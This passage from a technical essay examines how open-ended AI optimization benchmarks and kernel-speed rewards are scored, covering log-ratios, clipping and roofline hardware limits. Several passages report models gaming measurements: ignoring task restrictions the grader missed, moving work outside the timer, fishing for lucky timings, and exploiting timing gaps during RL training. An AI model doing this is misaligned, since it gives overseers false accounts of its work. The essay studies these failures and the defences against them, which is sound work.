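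When Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2025) described the suite as "saturated or close to saturated" and no longer useful for ruling anything out. Scores on the training task tripled in the next five months, so saturation there can't mean that they had stopped rising. The task could still show which of two models was better, but it could no longer show whether a model fell short of a skilled person, which is what Anthropic had designed it to test.

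In the Mythos Preview card of April 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting the tasks scored between 0 and 1 because they no longer separated recent models, and kept the open-ended tasks for comparison only. It made an exception for the compiler task, which is scored by the share of complex tests passed. No model had reached the 90% threshold on that task, and the results still differed. A score with a fixed maximum remains useful as long as models are well below it, as MLE-bench also shows.

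### What a speedup of 52× means

In a footnote to *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic warns against treating the absolute speedup as a real-world gain in training speed, because its size depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A company's production training code has already had years of optimization, so an agent couldn't make it 52 times faster by the same means. Anthropic recommends comparing models with each other and with a person on the same task.

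The comparison between models is sound because they all start from the same program. The comparison with a person is looser, because it shows that Mythos Preview went much further than someone does in a working day, but not how far that person would get in a month. Speedup also isn't proportional to effort, so 52× is not thirteen times the achievement of 4×. For the kernel task, Anthropic estimates that a person needs one hour to reach 4×, eight hours to reach 200× and forty hours to reach 300×. Going from 200× to 300× therefore takes 32 more hours, though it is only a further factor of 1.5.

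The kernel results also show that an open-ended score can depend on the scaffold, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. With the standard scaffold, the best speedup was 252× for Opus 4.5, 190× for Opus 4.6 and 399× for the next model, Mythos Preview. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427×, more than Mythos Preview did with the standard one. Each figure is the best of several runs, so luck also affects it.

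Some high scores came from breaking the rules. Anthropic used to report two other versions of the kernel task that restricted which optimizations were allowed. Its scaffold repeatedly prompts the model to consider whether it could do more, and this often led models to ignore the restrictions in ways the grader missed. Anthropic dropped both versions because the scores reflected willingness to disobey as well as skill. On the training task, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed section and moved the computation there, so the timer measured only a lookup. Anthropic excluded such runs.

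When every improvement counts, a model also has an incentive to exploit measurement noise. After finishing a different optimization job inside the company, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them labelled as repeats of identical code in search of a lucky timing. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median in its own notes was about 7.58. If the task had only required a time below a threshold well above both numbers, there would have been no reason to search for a lucky timing.

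Fixed parts of the training task other than the starting code and the bar also caused trouble. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports scores from a re-run with a fixed processor: 26.49× for Sonnet 5, 50.67× for Opus 4.7 and 69.61× for Mythos 5. These figures don't simply continue the earlier series, because the measuring procedure changed. Mythos 5's result would also exceed the 64× limit on Dong and colleagues' score. If models often reach a limit, Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the reference is too weak and needs replacing.

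### What later cards rely on

Since the suite lost its original purpose, Anthropic has based its decisions mainly on evidence from actual research work. For Opus 4.5, it surveyed 18 of its technical staff, and none thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research job. For Mythos Preview, one of 18 thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The company also published examples of the model's mistakes and asked whether AI was speeding up its overall progress. According to the Sonnet 5 card's summary, Anthropic reached its conclusion about Mythos 5 because it had seen no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones.

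This evidence doesn't depend on a reference solution that a model could surpass, but it is much harder to check. The survey covered only 18 people, and Anthropic concedes that the judgement about replacing researchers is difficult to make transparent to outsiders. None of this evidence could serve as a training reward, because training needs a numerical score within minutes or hours.

Outside evaluators have run into the same limit. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's ability. It said it would need more hard tasks to do so. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks, and supplemented this with its own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities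 are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

METR has kept using the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the public contest, as one of its tasks. In November, METR judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, primarily because of its performance on this task and what Anthropic had disclosed. The public contest records running time, so it is still possible to measure how much a model beats the human record by.

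## Scores that keep rising above the reference

A designer who removes the cap still has to decide how much extra credit a better result earns. Take the program that runs for 100 seconds as first written and 60 seconds in the designer's reference solution. The raw speedup ignores the reference. The linear normalized gap measures the distance from baseline to reference by subtraction, and the log-ratio measures it by division:

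$$s_{\log} = \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}$$

| Running time | Raw speedup | Linear gap, using times | Linear gap, using speeds | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s (baseline) | 1× | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 s | 1.25× | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 60 s (reference) | 1.67× | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 s | 2× | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| 25 s | 4× | 1.88 | 4.50 | 2.71 |
| 10 s | 10× | 2.25 | 13.50 | 4.51 |

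All the scales rank the programs in the same order, but the distances between scores differ from scale to scale. With the linear gap, they also depend on whether the designer records time or speed. In seconds, no program can score above 2.5, because none can take less than 0 seconds. In runs per hour, the score has no upper limit, and going from 25 to 10 seconds earns 9 points instead of 0.37. The log-ratio is the same either way, because replacing time with speed only changes the sign of both logarithms.

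### Deriving the logarithm

Dong and colleagues derive the logarithm from two requirements. The score of a positive quantity shouldn't depend on its unit, so it can only be a function $f$ of the ratio $x = J/J_{\text{base}}$. Credit should also add up when improvements are combined. If one change makes a program $x$ times as fast and a second makes the result $y$ times as fast again, then

$$f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)$$

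Setting $x = y = 1$ gives $f(1) = 0$. Applying the same improvement $n$ times gives $f(x^n) = n f(x)$, and the same argument with the $n$th root of $x$ gives $f(x^{1/n}) = f(x)/n$. Together these give $f(x^q) = q f(x)$ for every fraction $q$, and if $f$ is continuous, for every real number $q$. Any positive $x$ equals $e^{\ln x}$, so

$$f(x) = f(e)\,\ln x = k \ln x$$

The two requirements leave only the constant $k$ open. Choosing $k = 1/\ln(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})$ makes the reference score 1, which gives the log-ratio.

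In the table, a 2× speedup scores 1.36 and a 4× speedup scores twice as much. The score can also be divided among the factors that make up a speedup. For the 25-second program's 4× speedup, the agent's own factor of 1.28 accounts for 0.48 of the 2.71 points.

One can reject the second requirement, which values every doubling equally, because doublings don't all take the same effort. In Anthropic's kernel task, going from 200× to 300× takes a person an estimated 32 hours, four times as long as reaching 200×. With 4× as the reference, those 32 hours raise a log-ratio score of 3.8 by only 0.3 points.

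The logarithm also requires a quantity with a natural zero, such as running time. A ratio of two correlations means little if either can be negative. For quantities without a natural zero, including many Kaggle competition metrics, Dong and colleagues keep the linear gap.

### When a few tasks decide the average

When a benchmark averages scores over many tasks, an uncapped scale lets a single task outweigh the rest. In one of ALE-Bench's 40 programming contests, the scores span four orders of magnitude. The top two contests (5% of the tasks) contribute 79% of the benchmark's total under the linear gap, but 11% under the log-ratio. The scale also affects the ranking, as the log-ratio split the ten best of the newer models into three tiers, while the linear gap couldn't separate them.

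Raw speedups have the same problem. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues) reports a speedup of 1,062× on one problem in a set of 94 kernel problems. That problem alone would add 11.3× to an ordinary average, which is more than most of the kernels achieved. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 4.04×, and it falls only to about 3.8× without that problem.

Taking logarithms doesn't help when the reference barely beats the baseline, because the denominator is then close to zero. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert's patch made the program 1.001 times as fast. An agent that doubled the program's speed would score

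$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.001} \approx 693$$

Dong and colleagues calculate that this one task would hold a third of the whole benchmark's score.

### The clip at three reference gaps

They therefore limit the score on each task:

$$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ s_{\log}\right)\right)$$

With scores clipped at 3, each of $n$ tasks can add at most $3/n$ to the average, or 0.075 points on ALE-Bench. Dong and colleagues say that the number 3 is a convention. The choice makes little difference on ALE-Bench, where only 4% of runs reach 3. Agreement with the human contest ratings stays between 0.90 and 0.94 whether scores are clipped at 2, at a higher value or not at all.

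Because of the clip, the score cannot rank the very best results. If the reference is $R$ times as fast as the baseline, a program reaches the clip at a speedup of $R^3$. In the example, that is 4.63×, or 21.6 seconds, so programs that take 20 and 10 seconds tie again. The clip comes at 64× with a reference of 4×, but at only 1.73× with a reference of 1.2×. The ceiling is therefore lowest on tasks with the weakest references, where agents are most likely to go far beyond the reference. In the re-run of 13 Terminal-Bench tasks described in the previous section, the clip applied often on four, a sign that their references were weak.

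The clip also can't fix the task with the 1.001× patch, where the score would rise from 0 to 3 between speedups of 1× and 1.003×, a range that ordinary timing noise can cover. Dong and colleagues exclude such tasks in advance by requiring a minimum margin between baseline and reference.

### Counting tenfold cuts in error

Accuracy needs a different treatment, because it has a maximum. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, collected 20 tasks from machine-learning papers, in which an agent has 24 hours on one GPU to train the best model it can, without any starting code. They first convert each result $J$ into

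$$\phi(J) = -\log_{10}\left|J - J_{\text{opt}}\right|$$

where $J_{\text{opt}}$ is the best value the metric allows, such as 1 for accuracy or 0 for an error. They then put $\phi$ into the linear normalized gap. The worst valid run by any agent scores 0, and the best published result at the benchmark's release scores 1. The score has no cap, and a run that fails to produce a valid result gets 0.

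One of the tasks is a set of short arithmetic word problems on which the best published accuracy was 94.2%. If the worst run had reached 42%, the scores would be:

| Accuracy | Distance to 100% | Linear gap | AIRS-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (worst run) | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 94.2% (published) | 0.058 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.09 | 1.76 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1.11 | 2.76 |

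Going from 90% to 99% earns one point, as does going from 99% to 99.9%, because each step cuts the error tenfold. On the linear gap, a perfect model would score only 1.11, so removing the cap would make almost no difference. The AIRS-Bench score is the same log-ratio, applied to the distance from the optimum instead of to the result.

This distance can be zero, which makes the score infinite. On a test of 1,000 questions, correcting a model's only mistake would raise its score from an ordinary value to infinity.

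The lower anchor is also unstable, because it depends on the worst run. If another agent produced a run with 10% accuracy, the 90% model's score would rise from 0.76 to 0.80 and the 99.9% model's would fall from 2.76 to 2.48, though neither model had changed.

So far, agents' average scores have stayed below 1. In the first evaluation, in February 2026, 14 agents averaged 0.24, and only 1.55% of the combinations of agent and task beat the published result. In August, *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reported an average of 0.684 for a newer agent. That average rose to 0.729 when a language model chose which experiments to run, partly based on small trial runs. Both evaluations used results published before the benchmark's release as their upper anchors, so a score of 1 means the same thing in both.

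### The unit still comes from the old anchors

Without a cap, a faster program again gets a higher score on its task. But the size of a point still depends on the distance from baseline to reference, so a score of 3 doesn't represent a fixed amount of improvement. The 25-second program scores 2.71 against the 60-second reference. It would score 2 if the designer had tuned the reference for longer and recorded 50 seconds, and 1.22 if the reference had included the techniques published since and taken 32 seconds.

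Changing the reference doesn't change how agents rank on a single task, but it can change how they rank on average across tasks. Each doubling of speed adds 3.8 points when the reference is 1.2 times as fast as the baseline, but only half a point when the reference is 4 times as fast. An agent that does well on tasks with weak references will therefore average higher than one that does equally well on tasks with strong references.

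*KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to speed up kernels for Arm processors and compared the results with kernels from four software collections. On one type of processor, kernels from an agent built on GLM-5.3 averaged 2.74 times the speed of those in ncnn, a general-purpose library for running neural networks. They averaged 1.95 times the speed of those in llama.cpp, a program for running language models, and 0.50 times the speed of those in KleidiAI, which Arm's own engineers tuned by hand. The collections differed both in which kernels they contained and in how much work people had already put into them.

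The pattern is clearer in individual kernels. For RMSNorm, a step that rescales a network's intermediate values, llama.cpp's kernel was only 1.3 times as fast as plain code that processes one number at a time, and agents' kernels were typically 6 times as fast as llama.cpp's. For matrix multiplication with compressed weights, the existing kernels were already 25 to 29 times as fast as plain code, and agents' kernels reached only 0.57 to 0.69 of their speed. Compared with plain code, however, agents' kernels were about 8 times as fast for RMSNorm and 14 to 20 times as fast for matrix multiplication. With plain code as the baseline, the unclipped log-ratio would be about 7.8 for RMSNorm and below 0.9 for matrix multiplication.

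Across 79 kernels, the correlation between the reference's advantage over plain code and the agents' advantage over the reference was −0.69. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because the reference's running time affects the two quantities in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues conclude that a large speedup often reflects a poorly optimized reference. The arithmetic doesn't weaken that conclusion, since it is how a slow reference inflates the score.

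A designer can score agents without a reference solution. In FML-bench, Zou and colleagues divide the gain over the baseline by the metric's full range, from its theoretical worst value to its best. For accuracy, a score of 0.05 then always means a gain of five percentage points. But a gain from 50% to 55% counts the same as one from 94% to 99%. And because the score still starts from the baseline, a task with a 94% baseline can never contribute more than 0.06.

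### False speedups in training

In training, an extreme reward changes the model, and sometimes the speedup behind it isn't real. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on KernelBench in which 82 of 250 generated programs exploited a gap in the timing procedure. The apparent overall speedup was 18×. After closing the gap, its developers still saw occasional false speedups from GPU disturbances, even though they timed each program for up to half an hour. They now remeasure any speedup above 3× or twice the previous best on a second GPU, and accept it only if the two results agree within 10%.

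Taking the logarithm or setting a limit helps less here than one might expect. Suppose three correct kernels run at 1.1×, 1.5× and 2×, and a timing fault gives a fourth an apparent 100×. With group-relative policy optimization, the training method from the previous section, the advantages are:

| Measured speedup | Advantage, raw speedup | Advantage, log₂ | Advantage, log₂ limited to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
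| 1.1× | −0.59 | −0.74 | −0.85 |
| 1.5× | −0.58 | −0.57 | −0.56 |
| 2× | −0.57 | −0.41 | −0.28 |
| 100× (false) | 1.73 | 1.72 | 1.70 |

With the raw speedup, the three real results are almost indistinguishable, but the logarithm and the limit restore the differences between them. The false result still gets about 1.7 in every column because the method divides by the spread of the rewards, so the model learns to repeat whatever produced that result. The only way to prevent this is to detect the fault. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a reward that counts speed only after a kernel passes the correctness checks, and that treats an anomalous speedup as a failure. If such a rule relies on size alone, it can reject real speedups, which can be enormous. Two of the 209 kernels that Qu and colleagues published are more than 100 times as fast as their baselines, and the benchmark's own checks accepted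 both.

### Bounded and logarithmic speedup rewards

Recent projects give different reasons for not using the raw speedup. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) uses $\ln S$, where $S$ is the speedup, to guide a search for faster kernels. It argues that a 2× gain on a well-optimized kernel may be harder to achieve than a 50× gain on an unoptimized one. With the logarithm, the 50× gain earns 5.6 times the reward of the 2× gain instead of 25 times, but it still earns more because the formula doesn't account for how well optimized the starting kernel was.

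Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, base the reward on $\log_2 S$, where $S$ is the speedup over the baseline. They limit this value to between −0.5 and 4, so a kernel earns nothing more for going beyond 16×. The limits are meant to stabilize training and keep outliers from dominating it. They also subtract a penalty when a kernel's running time varies a lot between runs. For programs translated from C, the baseline is sequential CPU code, so a 16× speedup there is a very different achievement from 16× over PyTorch on a GPU.

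Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, give 1.4 points for a kernel that compiles and is correct, and add

$$\min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 S)^2,\ 1.5\right)$$

Squaring makes the second doubling worth three times as much as the first, but speedups beyond the 4× limit earn nothing more. They set the limit because of noise, including false speedups above 15× late in training. The limit matters more for them than in the example above because they don't divide by the spread of the rewards, so a reward of 100 would cause a correspondingly large change to the model. They describe typical speedups during training as well below the limit, but four of their five example kernels exceed it, and the ones at 5.18× and 9.13× both earned the maximum reward of 2.9.

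The table compares these rules with the simple 3× clip in *Dr. Kernel*. It leaves out the credit for correctness.

| Speedup | ln S | log₂ S, at most 4 | 0.375 (log₂ S)², at most 1.5 | S, at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| 2× | 0.69 | 1 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 4× | 1.39 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 16× | 2.77 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100× | 4.61 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu and colleagues also found that a reward based only on speedup could favor work on the wrong part of a program. In one case, the model's own kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the GPU time, compared with 86% in a better solution. They added the kernel's share of GPU time to the reward, where it can contribute at most 1 point.

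The clearest test of a bounded reward comes from Dai and colleagues, whose four-level reward stops rising once a kernel is 5% faster than both PyTorch modes. They trained a second model with the raw speedup over torch.compile as the reward. The model trained on levels produced faster kernels, with an average speedup of 2.11× against 1.25× for the second model. It beat torch.compile with 96.8% of its kernels, compared with 60.4% for the second model. The difference in correctness was small, with 98.8% of kernels correct for the model trained on levels and 96.8% for the second.

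The experiment compared the levels only with the raw ratio, not with a logarithm, so it is weaker evidence against rewarding results above the reference than it seems. Dai and colleagues attribute the raw ratio's worse performance to outliers and a bias towards easy kernels, both of which a logarithm would also reduce. Their starting model beat torch.compile on 27.2% of the problems, so it had yet to reach the top level on most of them. The trained model reaches that level on nearly every problem, so further training with the same levels would have little left to reward.

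Qu and colleagues use the uncapped speedup as their system's score. They avoid a score based on the hardware limit because it flattens at high speedups. The system runs a separate search for each problem and doesn't train the model, so a 1,062× result on one problem can't outweigh a 2× result on another.

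## Using physical limits and estimated ceilings as anchors

The upper anchors described so far were mostly results that someone had achieved, so a better agent can pass them. For running times, a designer can instead calculate the hardware limit, the shortest time a chip could take to do the work. This limit doesn't change when a software library gets faster.

### The roofline bound

A computation has to do arithmetic and move data between the chip and its main memory. A chip can do both at once, so the running time is at least the larger of two numbers:

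$$T_{\text{limit}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak compute rate}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

This is the roofline bound. *CUDABench* (2026), a benchmark that scores kernels against it, gives the peak rates of NVIDIA's A40 as 37.4 trillion operations per second and 696 gigabytes per second. The table applies these rates to two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices with four bytes per number.

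| Task | Operations | Time for arithmetic | Data moved | Time for data | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the matrices | 17 million | 0.0004 ms | 201 MB | 0.29 ms | 0.29 ms |
| Multiply them | 137 billion | 3.67 ms | 201 MB | 0.29 ms | 3.67 ms |

Matrix addition and matrix multiplication both read two matrices and write a third, so they move the same amount of data. Memory bandwidth limits the addition, but arithmetic speed limits the multiplication because it does more operations per byte. On this chip, arithmetic speed becomes the limit above about 54 operations per byte.

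The number of bytes a program moves depends on how it is written. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that multiplies its input by one matrix and the result by another. If each multiplication is a separate kernel, the intermediate result goes out to main memory and back, so the program moves 2.03 MB and takes at least 1.00 microseconds on an H100. A single fused kernel can keep the intermediate result on the chip, which cuts the data moved to 0.99 MB and the minimum time to 0.82 microseconds. If a designer used 1.00 microseconds as the limit, a good kernel could therefore beat it.

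### SOL-ExecBench

Lin and colleagues built NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench, released in March 2026, around this bound. They used a language model to extract 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models and selected 235 of those pieces as problems for the B200 chip.

A tool called SOLAR calculates the limit for each problem and input size. It traces the PyTorch program to find the operations and the sizes of their inputs and outputs. It then rewrites each operation in a standard notation and uses this to count arithmetic and data, assuming that a kernel may fuse neighbouring steps. It divides each count by the chip's corresponding peak rate. If SOLAR doesn't recognise an operation, a language model translates it into the notation, and SOLAR checks the translation by comparing its outputs with PyTorch's.

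Asking a language model directly for the limit is less reliable. Huang, Damani and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 270 KernelBench problems. The model was right on 224, but on only 19 of the 50 at the third level of difficulty. Of its 46 errors, 20 were off by more than a factor of ten.

One SOL-ExecBench problem, taken from the language model Jamba, multiplies two matrices and adds a third. It moves about 126 MB of data and does 427 operations per byte. Moving the data at the B200's 8 terabytes per second would take 0.016 ms, but the arithmetic would take at least 0.06 ms, which sets the limit.

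The score compares the kernel's time $T_k$ with the baseline's time $T_b$ and the limit $T_{\text{SOL}}$ (for "speed of light"):

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{SOL}})} = \frac{1}{1+g}, \qquad g = \frac{T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}}{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}$$

Here $g$ is the share of the gap between baseline and limit that the kernel leaves open. A kernel that matches the baseline has $g = 1$ and scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit has $g = 0$ and scores 1. Closing half the gap gives 0.67 and closing nine tenths gives 0.91. Scores for very slow kernels approach 0, and incorrect kernels score 0.

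### Speedup and distance from the limit

Lin and colleagues had agents write kernels for all the problems, then compared each kernel's speedup over PyTorch with its distance from the limit. The two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.10$ on log scales). A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the limit.

On any single workload, however, the two quantities are tied together. If $T_{\text{ref}}$ is PyTorch's time, then

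$$\frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{T_k} \times \frac{T_k}{T_{\text{SOL}}} = \frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{T_{\text{SOL}}}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the kernel, so doubling the speedup always halves the distance from the limit. The limit therefore doesn't help rank two kernels for the same workload. The correlation between speedup and distance from the limit vanishes only across workloads, because PyTorch is close to the limit on some and far from it on others. The limit is useful for comparing results on different tasks and for showing how much room for improvement is left.

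The agents' kernels had a median score of 0.732, with the PyTorch program as the baseline. A kernel with that score has closed 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the limit. Lin and colleagues then made these kernels the baseline for future scoring, which resets their score to 0.5, so 0.732 isn't comparable with later scores on the public leaderboards.

They also report that the score correlates at 0.98 with the share of the gap closed, compared with 0.81 for speedup. This is weak support for the score. With PyTorch as the baseline, the share closed is $1 - g$ and the score is $1/(1+g)$, so the two would correlate strongly whatever the kernels were like.

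A kernel can score high and still be far from the limit. The table shows the leading results on the benchmark's four collections in autumn 2026. The kernels in the first three rows come from Qu and colleagues, who also give the limits relative to the baseline. Those in the last row come from the system in *ForgeKernel* (2026). The distance from the limit is approximate because it is one average divided by another.

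| Collection | Problems | Speedup at the limit | Speedup achieved | Distance from limit | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 10× | 4.04× | 2.5× | 0.823 |
| Fused operations | 82 | 10× | 3.62× | 2.8× | 0.819 |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 33 | 38× | 9.19× | 4.1× | 0.910 |
| Language-model serving | 26 | 29× | 5.54× | 5.2× | 0.815 |

The low-precision kernels have the highest score, although they are further from the limit than the kernels in the first two rows. Their baseline is so slow that a ninefold speedup closes most of the gap between the baseline and the limit. If the limit is 1 ms and the baseline takes 38 ms, a kernel that takes 4.1 ms scores 0.92. Making that kernel twice as fast would raise its score only to 0.97. Qu and colleagues used plain speedup in their search because of this flattening.

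### Six execution units instead of two resources

For CANN Bench, Gao and colleagues calculate a more detailed limit. Huawei's Ascend 910B2 has one kind of unit for matrix arithmetic, another for other arithmetic, three channels that move data between different memories, and a unit that writes matrix results back to main memory. All six can work at the same time. If $t_k(\delta)$ is the time that unit $k$ needs under a design $\delta$, the limit is

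$$T_{\text{HW}} = \min_{\delta}\ \max_{k}\ t_k(\delta)$$

For each design, the busiest unit determines the shortest possible time. The calculation then finds the best design by varying things like the number of cores and the size of the blocks into which a kernel splits its data, using only blocks that fit into the chip's small internal memories. It assumes that every unit runs at its peak rate, that the units' work overlaps perfectly and that launching the kernel takes no time.

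Treating each data channel separately can reveal bottlenecks that a bound with one memory term misses. Data movement sets the limit in 63% of the 1,060 test cases, non-matrix arithmetic in 26% and matrix arithmetic in 11%. But a more detailed bound also relies on more assumptions. If the calculation leaves out a clever design, the limit is too high and a real kernel might beat it.

CANN Bench uses the same score formula as SOL-ExecBench, but combines the result with other criteria. For each of the benchmark's 53 operators, a kernel earns 20 points for compiling, 30 for correct outputs and 50 times its performance score. A correct kernel that only matches the baseline therefore gets 75 of 100 points, and reaching the hardware limit adds the other 25.

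### The lower anchor still ages

Both benchmarks fix the top of the scale, but the score also depends on the baseline. The table shows how the score changes when the limit is 50 and a better baseline takes 60 instead of 100.

| Kernel's time | Score, baseline 100 | Score, baseline 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 75 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 55 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 |

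The score of the kernel that takes 75 falls from 0.67 to 0.29, although neither the kernel nor the chip has changed. Gao and colleagues introduced the limit because software baselines drift, but only a kernel exactly at the limit, the upper end of the scale, keeps its score.

A designer can leave the baseline out and report $T_{\text{SOL}}/T_k$, the fraction of the possible speed that the kernel reaches. For the kernel at 75, this is always 50/75, or 0.67. *CUDABench* scores kernels relative to attainable performance in this way, and *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) describes a benchmark that averages such fractions with more weight on important kernels. However, this number doesn't show whether a kernel is better than the software people already use, and it relies entirely on the calculated limit being right.

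### When no kernel can reach the limit

A calculated limit can be far below any achievable time. The basic roofline assumes that the chip reads each input from main memory only once. If the data don't fit into the chip's cache, the kernel has to read some of them again. Huang, Damani and colleagues calculated limits with and without this effect and compared them with PyTorch's speed on KernelBench:

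| KernelBench level | PyTorch's distance from the limit, unlimited cache | Same, actual cache size |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 4.3× | 1.9× |
| Middle | 21.6× | 10.5× |

Accounting for the cache cuts the apparent headroom by more than half on both levels. An agent or developer who trusted the simpler limit could use a lot of computation trying to reach a speedup that the chip can't deliver.

The cache's speed can also be the bottleneck. *From 80x to 385x* (2026) describes a heavily optimized kernel that searches for the closest match to each input. The kernel already uses 77% of the cache's bandwidth, which leaves room for a further speedup of only about 1.3×. An estimate based only on main memory, where the kernel uses 41% of the bandwidth, would put the possible speedup at 2.4×.

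A chip may also slow down to stay within its power or temperature limits, so it can't always sustain its peak rates. If the baseline in the earlier example is 100 and the true limit is 50, but the designer calculates a limit of 25, a perfect kernel scores 0.75. The error makes the task look unfinished when no further progress is possible, though it doesn't change how kernels rank on that task.

### When a kernel beats the limit

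SOL-ExecBench treats any time below the limit as a reason to audit both the limit and the kernel. Gao and colleagues list three possible causes: a poorly derived limit, cheating on the measurement, or something about the hardware that their model lacks. This helps catch impossible speedups, but it misses many false ones, because a kernel that hides half its work from the timer can still appear slower than the limit. Lin and colleagues' other checks rejected 589 of the agents' submissions (14.5%) for cheating.

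An honest kernel can also beat the calculated limit by doing less work than the designer counted. Suppose a program multiplies the two matrices from the first table and then adds up all the entries of the product. Counting the operations as written gives a limit of 3.67 ms on the A40. But with $A$ and $B$ as the matrices,

$$\sum_{i,j} (AB)_{ij} = \sum_k \left(\sum_i A_{ik}\right)\left(\sum_j B_{kj}\right)$$

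so a kernel can add up the columns of $A$ and the rows of $B$ and then multiply the two lists of sums. It never needs the full product. Reading the two matrices takes 0.19 ms, and that is now the limit, 19 times lower than before.

*Xe-Forge* (2026) reports cases on Intel GPUs where restructured matrix computations exceeded the roofline because they needed fewer operations. Changing the order of multiplication can also reduce the number of operations. Huang, Damani and colleagues examined a chain of four arrays in DeepSeek's attention mechanism, which a program can multiply in five orders. Compared with the most efficient order, the least efficient needs 22 times as many operations, and the usual left-to-right order needs about twice as many.

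Shortcuts can also depend on the data. If a matrix contains only zeros, a kernel written for this case can skip the multiplication. SOLAR uses only the sizes of arrays, not their values, so it can't account for such savings. They deserve credit if the task's real inputs always contain these zeros, but not if only the test data does.

Huang, Damani and colleagues observed no violations of SOLAR's limits. That is encouraging, but a program that runs many times slower than its limit would not violate it even if SOLAR had set the minimum runtime at, say, twice its correct value. The evidence should get stronger as agents' kernels get closer to the limits.

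CANN Bench lets the score rise above 1 when a kernel beats the limit. The formula's denominator is $T_k + T_b - 2T_{\text{SOL}}$, so as the baseline improves, a kernel can beat the limit by less and still make the denominator zero or negative. With a limit of 50 time units and a baseline of 60, a kernel that takes 41 scores 10, one that takes 40 causes a division by zero, and one that takes 39 scores −10. A developer who used this formula as a reward would have to withhold the score of any kernel that beats the limit until someone had checked it.

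### Each chip needs its own limit

A limit applies to one chip under stated conditions. For the same block of the language model Qwen3-4B, Huang, Damani and colleagues calculated limits of 0.61 ms on a B200 and 3.56 ms on an A6000, a factor of 5.8 apart. The value of an optimization also varies by chip. Fusing the block's operations lowers the limit by a factor of 1.8 on the B200 but 14.5 on the Jetson Thor, a robotics computer with much less memory bandwidth.

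A hardware limit depends on the chip and even on its clock speed. SOL-ExecBench locks its B200s at 1,500 MHz and calculates the limits for that speed. Qu and colleagues ran their search on B200s that reached about 1,965 MHz, where the minimum time for arithmetic is about 24% lower. Gao and colleagues calculated their limits for the Ascend 910B2, and *ForgeKernel* reports that CANN-Bench 2.0 has separate leaderboards for three other Ascend chips. A hardware limit can therefore stay valid through many software releases, but a new chip needs a new calculation.

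### Ceilings where no physical limit applies

A designer can't work out from bandwidth and clock speed how accurate a model could become or how cheap a building could be. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) had to set ceilings for such tasks in *OWE-Bench*. Its 26 engineering tasks range from speeding up databases to forecasting storm surges. The score is the fraction of the gap between the starting solution (0) and the ceiling (1) that a new solution closes, clipped to that range.

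They use five kinds of ceiling:

| Kind of ceiling | Tasks | Example of a result that scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | Solving every hidden chess puzzle |
| Engineering bound | 6 | Closing 95% of the gap to an estimated bound for a seismic simulation |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | Designing every building 0.37% more cheaply than the best known design |
| Estimate from a model or reference solution | 8 | Drawing the same graphics with 6.64 times fewer processor instructions |
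| Author's target | 2 | Reaching the top score that the author set for an aircraft design |

Ceilings based on exact answers require the least judgement, since a model can't do better than solving every puzzle. But they may be impossible to reach. One task's ceiling, for example, requires exact forecasts of 600 chemical concentrations. An unreachable ceiling overstates the room for improvement, as a loose roofline does.

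The engineering bounds combine physical limits with estimates. The bound for the seismic simulation is based on a kernel reaching 56% of the roofline's speed. Assuming 70% instead would lower the bound on the running time by a fifth. Another bound is based on quantum chemistry kernels reaching 35% of the chip's peak rate. These percentages may be realistic, but they don't come from the chip's specification.

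Five of these six tasks convert progress into a reward with

$$r = \frac{\ln\left(1/(1-p)\right)}{\ln 20}$$

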